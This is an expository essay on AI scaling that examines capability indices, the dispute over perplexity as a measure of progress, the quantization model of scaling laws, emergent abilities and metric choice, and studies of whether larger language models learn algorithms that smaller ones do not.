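If s is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. One more unit of capability raises this to 73 per cent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. In this formula, the step from 88 to 95 per cent represents the same gain in capability as the step from 50 to 73. This is a reasonable way to correct for the ceiling on accuracy, but it assumes a particular S-shaped curve, and another could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

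The assumption matters most near the ceiling, since a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Anyone fitting the index must therefore replace 100 per cent with a lower score, such as 99 or 99.9 per cent, which imply capabilities 4.6 and 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the current version of the index.

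*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing can matter even when the ranking is secure. Zhu estimated the quality of AI models from their benchmark scores in a similar way, to track the price of AI services at constant quality. When he left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the yearly change in the price index moved by 0.49 log points. His main estimate of that change was a fall of 0.73 log points, so the choice of benchmarks had a large effect on the apparent rate of progress.

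In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best score had risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Extending that line to mid-November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90 per cent interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval.

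Quality that grows steadily over time is growing strongly sub-linearly with compute if compute is growing exponentially. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that rate continued, a gain of 14 points a year would be about 6 or 7 points per doubling of compute, and each further 14 points would need another four- to fivefold increase. Training compute may have grown at a different rate since then. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that newly added AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, but their figure counts all new chips rather than the size of training runs.

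Even an exact figure would not show the effect of scale alone, because developers also improved their methods over the same period. Leading models without reasoning training had gained only about 6 points a year. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments begun that year, that the speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If scale were the cause, both companies would have had to suddenly scale faster, about a year apart. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that each company's progress sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training rewards its successes. The index itself may also explain part of the change in slope, because many new mathematics and coding benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and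 reasoning models are especially good at these.

Families of models that differ mainly in size give a better idea of what parameters alone contribute. Epoch's data include six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba released together in 2024.

| Parameters (billions) | Index score | Points per doubling since previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.3 | |
| 1.5 | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 112.7 | 4.5 |
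| 14 | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 119.2 | 2.6 |

The gain per doubling shrinks at every step. It also shrinks in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, from about 3.2 points per doubling between 8 and 70 billion parameters to 1.4 between 70 and 405 billion. The scaling law gives a reason to expect this. Models in one family train on broadly the same data, so the data term stays constant while the parameter term shrinks. But Epoch's error ranges are wide, from 63 to 99 for the smallest Qwen model, and the shape of the curve depends on the index's units. The families are therefore only moderate evidence that returns diminish on this index when developers add parameters and little else.

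### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a standard measure of progress. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so a log-perplexity of 0.76 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−0.76, or about 47 per cent. Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He wanted developers to compare their models on perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

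Pachocki also published measurements of OpenAI's own models, taken before their later stages of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability rises from 37 to 47 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from those ten percentage points alone that they would separate a fluent but unreliable chatbot from a system that does original research.

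Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the figures as evidence in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, still had room to improve.

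This acceleration does not contradict the scaling law, which relates loss to parameters and data, not dates. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the sudden fall in loss came from better methods and delayed scaling, and is little evidence about the return on each unit of scale. The held-out data were a small sample of OpenAI's own code, which may also have affected the curve.

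Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 study that made scaling laws for language models widely known, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also said that a limit on pretraining might go wrong because companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

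OpenAI's models support the objection that models with similar loss can differ greatly in quality. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to little change in loss over a longer period, the almost three years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those two models differ by 27 points on Epoch's index. Someone who judged quality by loss would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress in that time.

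In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this effect in models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models, the index score at fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the best score, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

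METR researchers suggest that the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Perplexity measures one prediction at a time, so a model that can check an intermediate result and correct a mistake may solve far more problems than another that predicts text equally well.

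Mowshowitz notes that perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer predictions for the same passage, but each one is harder, so its loss per token can be higher even if it predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss on a passage by the number of characters in it would correct for differences in tokens, but would not make loss sensitive to later training.

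Loss is a narrow measure, which is partly an advantage when the question is about scale alone. It can be measured before a model has had any reinforcement learning, so it isolates the effect of pretraining better than a capability index does. Researchers have found that loss follows a power law over wide ranges, more than seven orders of magnitude in some of the 2020 measurements. The commenter's forecast of "sub linear growth in quality" is therefore well supported if quality means a reduction in loss. If quality means ability, the same models can show diminishing, steady or accelerating returns, depending on how ability is measured. A smooth curve on any of these measures may also be an average over many abrupt changes.

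## Can smooth average progress hide abrupt changes?

Loss is an average over millions of predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if a network learns each thing it knows all at once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of scaling laws on this possibility.

### The quantization model

The theory assumes that what a network must learn comes in indivisible units, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A quantum may be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of use, starting with the most used. Use also falls off as a power law. The quantum in position k helps with a share of predictions

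p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1.

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the prediction from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has loss a on the predictions they serve and loss b on the rest:

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

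The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that still lack their quantum. It is close to the area under the curve of k^−(α+1) from n onwards, divided by ζ(α+1), and that area is n^−α/α. So

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α, which is the parameter term of the scaling law.

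With α = 0.34, the value fitted to the Chinchilla runs, a network must learn about 1,000 quanta before the share of predictions that need a quantum it hasn't learned drops to 8 per cent, and about 440,000 before that share drops below 1 per cent. After n quanta, the next one removes only a fraction α/n of the reducible loss. At n = 1,000 that is about 0.03 per cent, which is too small to see on a loss curve. But the few predictions that need the new quantum improve all at once.

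The theory also predicts how loss depends on data. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, rare quanta require large datasets, and the reducible loss should fall with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)), where α is the parameter exponent. The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the parameter exponent. For α = 0.34 it should be about 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 from Hoffmann's fit. But the simple version of the theory does not fit the later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues well. That refit gave 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the theory predicts 0.26.

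If the theory is roughly right, diminishing returns in loss are a poor guide to how much a network is learning. Doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta but removes only 21 per cent of the reducible loss, because the new quanta are useful less often than the old ones. A network could therefore keep learning new algorithms while its quality grows sub-linearly, but the theory does not specify how many of the quanta are algorithms. A network that only memorised rarer and rarer facts would produce the same loss curve.

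### Parity problems and ordinary text

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on data they had designed to fit it. A parity problem asks whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They made 500 versions, each with its own hidden set of 3 bits out of 100, and added a label identifying the version. A network that has found only two of the three bits does no better than chance, so performance on each version is close to all-or-nothing. They set α to 0.4, so the most common version made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

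Michaud and colleagues trained simple networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell roughly as a power law of network size, data and training time. On each version of the task, the networks did badly below a certain scale and did well once they passed it. They learned the versions roughly in order from most to least common, and the results varied more with network size than with data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting parameters may influence which versions it learns. The experiment shows that abrupt improvements on individual versions can produce a smooth average curve in real networks, but it doesn't show whether ordinary text has the same structure.

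To find out, they measured the loss of seven Pythia models, a family of open language models trained on the same text, on each of about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding parameters that only encode the vocabulary. Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models, but the largest did not fit it. Loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes.

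Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics for this difference, calling a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. Most tokens would be polygenic, and their curves would look smooth for the same reason that the average does. This is plausible, since predicting a word can draw on grammar, topic and facts together. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because a smooth curve for a single token could come from many small jumps or from gradual improvement. Parity tasks avoid this problem only because their designers knew what the units were.

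Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They grouped predictions by how training on each would change the model's parameters, since predictions that rely on the same machinery should produce similar changes. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, and the group sizes roughly followed a power law with about the exponent the theory requires. They call this finding tentative. The required exponent is itself uncertain, because the derivation concerns reducible loss, while 0.083 describes the fall in total loss. The fit to the Chinchilla runs, which separates out the irreducible part, gives an exponent four times as large.

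### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The argument about sudden changes in language models began with test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. In the paper's examples, models perform at about chance over a wide range of sizes and then improve sharply. GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until it reached 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion.

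Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which people wrongly blamed a failure on a model's design. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the changes they had suggested, at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion. This is fairly good evidence that scale can bring a new ability without a new design, though it doesn't show how PaLM does the task.

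However, the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher beat chance at 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla at 70 billion, with similar training compute. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that better data could also lower the threshold.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

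| Accuracy per token | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token can rise steadily while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, the jump in arithmetic scores disappeared. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that larger models produced an increasingly correct sequence of digits. Small tests can also exaggerate jumps. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, and so appear to have no ability.

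Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the correct answers was improving even in models whose scores were still flat. But they thought the metric didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to produce a long answer.

People may also have good reason to care about the all-or-nothing score, since a program with one wrong line may be useless even if every other line is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may choose the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, too late for it to help them predict it. This is a sound objection to the claim that abilities are predictable. But it doesn't show that a sudden jump implies a new algorithm, because a lower error rate is enough to produce the jump in the table.

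### Thresholds in loss

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's scores on 12 tests with its loss rather than its size.

On eight tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores, so in these experiments size affected scores only by changing the loss. A small model could pass the same threshold by training for longer,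 unless the lowest loss it can reach is above the threshold.

To rule out an effect of scoring, Du and colleagues measured the probability the models gave to the correct option in MMLU and C-Eval. This also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. They then used the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some jumps disappear. It is the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The Brier score improved even while the loss was still above the threshold.

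Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not progress on the task. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always chooses option A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Models can therefore get from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, and only a score below 0.75 indicates that they can distinguish right options from wrong ones. The models' scores fell below 0.75 at about the same loss as before.

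This is a good answer to the charge that scoring creates every jump, but it covers only the two multiple-choice exams. Those exams test knowledge, but also whether a model can match each option to its letter and reply with the right letter. The threshold might mark where models learn this format, and they may already have known many of the answers. Format can't explain the results on the mathematical word problems, which have open answers, but Du and colleagues scored those only by exact match. So no single test gives evidence against both scoring and format as explanations. The change they found is also a bend in the curve, since scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2.

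### Many networks of the same size

Most published scaling curves use one network of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, which differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The digits were in reverse order, with markers that helped the networks line them up.

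At many sizes, the 200 networks split into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. But someone who trained only one network at each size could have seen a sudden jump where their runs happened to switch from the failing cluster to the successful one. With other seeds, they would have seen smooth improvement.

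The split between the two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring did not create it. No single-layer network succeeded, however wide it was, although these networks were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on. Some three-layer networks succeeded, mostly at larger sizes. A jump at some size can therefore mean that smaller networks can't learn a skill, or only that they seldom do. A single failed run can't distinguish these cases, so it isn't enough to show that larger learners find algorithms that smaller ones never would.

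Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen models, randomised part of the top of each network, and trained them further on a mixture of news and exam questions, because they could not afford to train large language models from scratch 80 times. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the model with 0.5 billion parameters sometimes learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and sometimes scored almost nothing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time. Across runs, the loss on exam answers also formed clusters, while the loss on the whole training mixture varied smoothly. This supports the suspicion that format explains some of the jump on MMLU, although retraining the top of a finished model only roughly approximates training a new one.

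Their experiment with grammar comes closest to showing a change of algorithm. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and another rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn that can sing does move", where the second wrongly moves "can". On test sentences like this, a network that follows the English rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the other scores zero.

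Most three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent, which means that they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, and a few scored zero. The larger networks thus learned a consistent procedure from the same data that most of the smaller ones had failed to learn one from, and it succeeded and failed on different inputs. The average score alone would hide this difference, as well as the fact that extra size did not guarantee the right procedure.

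### Jumps, curves and algorithms

The dispute over emergent abilities is mostly about whether scores change suddenly. Both sides tend to overestimate how much the answer would settle, because a jump may mean only that a larger network makes fewer mistakes in the same procedure.

A smooth curve can hide the appearance of a new procedure. A network that adds each column separately and never carries will answer 384 to 226 + 168, getting two of the three digits of 394 right. If it learns to carry, it gains only one digit here and nothing on sums that don't involve carrying. If it learns to carry in one column before another, its average score per digit will rise in small steps, and a graph over many model sizes could look almost straight. Partial credit detects gradual improvement better than exact matches do, but it can hide a change from one algorithm to another.

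*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that a jump can come from applying a pass mark to a smooth underlying score or from a new mechanism inside the network. Before anyone claims a new mechanism, the text recommends several checks, such as using a continuous score, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking inside the network for a measure that changes before the visible jump. The modular addition networks illustrate the last check, since their general method was forming well before their answers improved.

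According to Barez and colleagues, continuous scores, losses on single examples and internal representations sometimes change abruptly within one training run. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They consider it an open problem to determine which changes in behaviour come from changes in a network's mechanisms.

### A hidden transition in the Pythia models?

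In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) claims to have found a transition that does not appear in loss curves. Amin compared models' scores on HellaSwag, where a model chooses a sensible continuation of a short description, with their scores on TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Amin reports that truthfulness falls as reasoning improves in small models, but that the two improve together above a critical size. Amin puts this size at about 3.5 billion parameters for the Pythia family, although their loss follows a power law almost exactly.

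The relationship between two test scores can change without a visible change in average loss, but the evidence that this happened in Pythia is weak. The paper's most striking result is a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores. The abstract reports this correlation for models below the critical size of 3.5 billion parameters, but elsewhere the paper reports it for all eight Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters. Two of those models are well above the critical size, and if the relationship had clearly reversed there, the correlation across all eight should have been weaker. Such a strong correlation is better evidence for a steady trade-off than for a transition.

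The location of the transition is uncertain too. Amin's 95 per cent interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends beyond the largest Pythia model. Elsewhere, Amin treats the 1-billion-parameter model as being at the critical point and the 2.8-billion-parameter model as already past it. Part of the problem is the measure, which divides the change in one score between neighbouring model sizes by the change in the other. When the truthfulness score hardly moves, a small error can reverse the sign of the result.

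Amin offers other families of models as confirmation, 16 in all, but the critical size varies between them from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters, and some families have no critical size. One of these is Qwen3, with five models, where Amin takes the lack of a transition as confirmation that carefully selected data removes it. Amin calls the OLMo family independent confirmation, but used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the boundary on which OLMo then falls. Between two OLMo sizes, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1 per cent, and two models with the same truthfulness score can't show a change of direction.

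Another argument is that the negative correlation turns positive in all five families tested when Amin divides both scores by model width. Width grows much faster with model size than the scores do, so dividing by it makes both numbers shrink together, and they would correlate even if the scores were unrelated. Amin acknowledges that this can happen and relies on measurements inside the networks instead.

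Much of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Wei and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's questions were selected to make GPT-3 answer wrongly. A model that learns more from human text also learns more human misconceptions, so it may do worse on such questions before it does better. Earlier researchers had found this U-shaped curve, and Amin says the paper formalises it.

If anything, the measurements inside the networks are evidence against a change of algorithm. In 38 of the 40 models Amin examined, no attention heads (the units that draw information from other parts of the input) represented reasoning and truthfulness in competing ways. Amin attributes the conflict to the output projection, the final step that converts a network's internal activity into scores for possible words, and reports that a wider projection reduced the conflict in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. On this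 account, the smaller model already has compatible representations, but its output is too narrow to express them both. This limits its performance, and larger models could do better without following different steps.

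## Do larger language models use algorithms that smaller ones never learn?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, argued that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. On this view, a larger model uses the same abilities more reliably, and people can bring them out more easily, but it gains no fundamentally new ones. Nostalgebraist never finished the post, and published it with a note about no longer fully supporting some of its claims.

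One argument for the view is that training rewards a network for repairing its worst weaknesses first, because raising the probability of the right word from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the loss as much as raising it from 50 to 100 per cent. A model should therefore become passable at almost everything while it is still small, and then improve slowly at all of it. Nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples of machine-written text and thought they fitted this pattern, because larger models wrote for longer before producing something absurd, but the absurdities were just as bad.

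Another argument is that prompting is a poor way to find out what a model can do. GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tests as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each test. That training brought out the smaller model's ability. Larger models are also better at inferring what a prompt asks for, and test scores don't separate this from skill at the task itself. In one set of translation experiments that nostalgebraist cites, a model that failed without examples had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation.

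Nostalgebraist also questioned an OpenAI report that models with 100 million parameters identify every president as George Washington, while models with 3 billion get the order right. When given a list of presidents with their dates, small versions of GPT-2 often ranked the correct next name among their ten most likely guesses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that had learned only which names belong to presidents would often rank the right one in its top ten.

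The view has a mixed record. Nostalgebraist knew of one exception, GPT-3's arithmetic, and added a note about early results from the BIG-Bench collection of tests, where some scores rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The post also predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and achieve little with it. Language models now produce original mathematics, so that prediction was wrong. But developers have also changed their training methods since then, so the failed prediction doesn't show that size produced the new ability. A fair test has to compare models that differ almost only in size.

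### Three ways to compare two countries

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asking language models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could name the country mentioned more often in its training text, which is France, with about 212 million mentions against Brazil's 67 million. It could always name the first country in the question, or always the last. Or it could compare the areas and name Brazil, which has 8.5 million square kilometres against France's roughly 0.55 million.

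To find out which strategy a model was using, they fitted a regression to its answers at many points during training. In outline,

P(model picks the first country) = σ(b + w × log(m₁/m₂) + u × log(v₁/v₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of times the model has seen each country mentioned, v₁ and v₂ are the true areas, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For "France or Brazil", the first logarithm (to base 10) is 0.50, which favours France, and the second is −1.19, which favours Brazil. If the question puts Brazil first, both logarithms change sign but b stays the same. Since the models saw every pair in both orders, b measures their preference for a position. Chan and colleagues then left out each term in turn. The more this reduced the regression's accuracy, the more that term explained the model's choices.

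They applied the method to four sizes of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish the training text and many intermediate versions. All four models first favoured the more frequently mentioned country and then favoured a position. The two smaller models still favoured a position when their training ended. In the two larger ones, the true areas eventually became the best predictor of the models' answers.

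| Parameters | Training tokens | Final accuracy | Tokens when true area took over | Parameters × tokens by then, or by the end (10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 trillion | 61% | never | 4 |
| 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 65% | never | 27 |
| 13 billion | 5.0 trillion | 74% | about 1 trillion | 13 |
| 32 billion | 5.0 trillion | 85% | about 400 billion | 13 |

Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 65 per cent after 5 billion tokens, when frequency strongly influenced its answers, and it scored the same at the end of training. Large countries tend to be mentioned more, so choosing the more familiar one is often right. A model that goes only by position scores exactly 50 per cent, because it gets each pair right in only one of the two orders.

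Chan and colleagues also gave the largest model eight other comparisons, including the birth years of famous people and the box-office takings of films. They asked all nine comparisons in two directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller, making 18 versions. At the earliest available point in training, frequency best predicted the model's answers in 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. The early answers therefore reflected familiarity rather than the beginnings of real knowledge. Even after a trillion tokens, the model had not mastered every comparison. It identified the more recently founded of two universities in both orders for only 35 per cent of pairs, and was wrong in both orders for 30 per cent.

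These strategies count as qualitatively different algorithms because they succeed and fail on different inputs. A model that relies on familiarity gets France and Brazil wrong in either order, one that relies on position gets them wrong in one order, and one that compares areas gets them right in both. Taken at face value, the result contradicts the de-noising view, since the larger models eventually adopted a strategy that the smaller ones never did.

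### How far does the result depend on size?

The regression describes a model's answers, and nobody has examined the circuits that produce them. If the answers follow true area, the model may be recalling two areas and comparing them, or it may store only rough information about which countries are big. Either would be a general procedure that the smaller models do not appear to use. But a small model might also compute something about area and give it too little weight to affect its answers. The larger models would then have strengthened a procedure that smaller ones already have, as nostalgebraist would expect. Further training on a few comparisons could help distinguish a missing procedure from a weak one, but Chan and colleagues did not try this on OLMo-2.

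Small values from the regression are also unreliable. When Chan and colleagues repeated the start of the 1-billion-parameter model's training, true value best predicted its answers on film takings and state populations within the first 200 steps. They attributed this to noise because the finished model was bad at both tasks. Yet the effect of true value on the film questions reached 5.4 percentage points, close to some of the frequency effects they accept as real in the same run. The largest model's result on country areas is much firmer, since by the end of training it gave the right answer in both orders for 78 per cent of pairs.

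Memorised comparisons are another possible explanation. Chan and colleagues tested for them in a small model of 163 million parameters, trained on ordinary text mixed with artificial sentences comparing the areas of countries. They left 4,644 of the 23,220 possible pairs out of the artificial sentences. True area came to explain the model's answers on those pairs about as well as on the others, so the model had not just stored a list of pairs. Chan and colleagues did not run this test on OLMo-2. A large model could have read some of the comparisons directly, though ordinary text probably contains few of the less obvious pairs.

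The training budgets do not explain the difference in any simple way. The smaller models saw about a fifth fewer tokens than the larger ones, but the larger ones changed strategy long before they had seen as many tokens as the smaller ones did in total. Compute (parameters times tokens) is a better basis for comparison. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models changed after about the same amount of compute. The 1-billion-parameter model received less than a third of that amount, and it may just have needed more training, since its accuracy was still climbing when training stopped, from 44 per cent at 0.7 trillion tokens to 61 per cent at 4 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence for a size threshold, because it received twice the compute at which the larger models changed, and its accuracy showed no clear upward trend.

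Even so, the threshold might depend on loss rather than size, like those that Du and colleagues found. With Besiroglu and colleagues' unrounded refitted scaling-law constants, the estimated reducible loss is about 0.23 both for the two larger models when they changed and for the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of its training, which would mean that the smaller model stopped very close to the threshold. Hoffmann's original constants give 0.33 and 0.34 for the larger models and 0.31 for the smaller one, which would put it past the threshold. Neither set of constants was fitted to OLMo-2, so the estimates can't settle the matter. The models' actual losses at those points would be a better guide.

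Experiments on models with 163 million parameters show that the task does not require a large network. Chan and colleagues trained these models for two passes over about a billion tokens and varied the share of artificial comparisons in the data. With none, or with 0.01 per cent, the models kept relying on position. With 0.1 per cent, or about a million tokens in each pass, true area began to affect their answers after about 2,500 of the 7,560 training steps. With 1 per cent, this happened within the first 1,000 steps, and the models never went through a phase of relying on position.

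A network one-sixth the size of the smallest OLMo-2 model can thus learn to compare countries if its data contains enough comparisons. The artificial sentences had exactly the same wording as the test questions, so the small model may fail on other wordings. Still, the OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters are probably large enough to learn the procedure, but they did not learn it from ordinary text, where comparisons are rare. This supports the claim that larger networks learn procedures that smaller ones do not learn from the same data, though it is evidence against the stronger claim that smaller networks cannot learn them from any data.

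Even late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar country. The new strategy had become dominant but had not completely replaced the old one. Similarly, the general method and the memorised table coexist for a time in networks that learn modular addition.

### A component missing at one billion parameters

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide the internal evidence that the country study lacks, but for a different task. They gave models up to twelve sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. The model then had to label a new sentence, which it could do only by working out the rule from the prompt.

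Gao and Gao traced the procedure in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers store, at each label, what kind of sentence came before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads in later layers attend to the labels whose stored information matches it and copy them. About two dozen other heads suppress whichever label came last, which keeps the model from repeating it. When they replaced the outputs of twenty of the reader heads with those from a prompt with different examples, the model's preference moved 60 per cent of the way to what it would have been on that prompt.

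Gao and Gao found the same kinds of parts at every size they tested in one family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In OLMo-2, the parts developed in a fixed order during training. The models learned to copy a repeated label first and to match by kind of sentence last. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model never developed readers and never learned the task. This comes closer than the country study to showing a missing procedure, because Gao and Gao looked for readers in the model and did not find them. But a 0.6-billion-parameter model in another family has readers, so a billion parameters cannot be too few in general, and something else about how OLMo-2 learns must raise the size it needs.

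One of their results fits the de-noising view. Suppose the examples label sentences about animals "food" and sentences about food "animal". A model can follow the examples or the ordinary meanings of the words, and researchers had previously found that only large models reliably follow the examples. Gao and Gao report that, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, models followed the swapped labels more strongly as the heads that push against a label acted more strongly on its ordinary meaning. The smallest model already had those heads, so a behaviour that seems to belong to large models may come from a part that small ones have in a weaker form. This is a correlation across only four model sizes, and other changes may have contributed.

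### Simple tasks in the Pythia family

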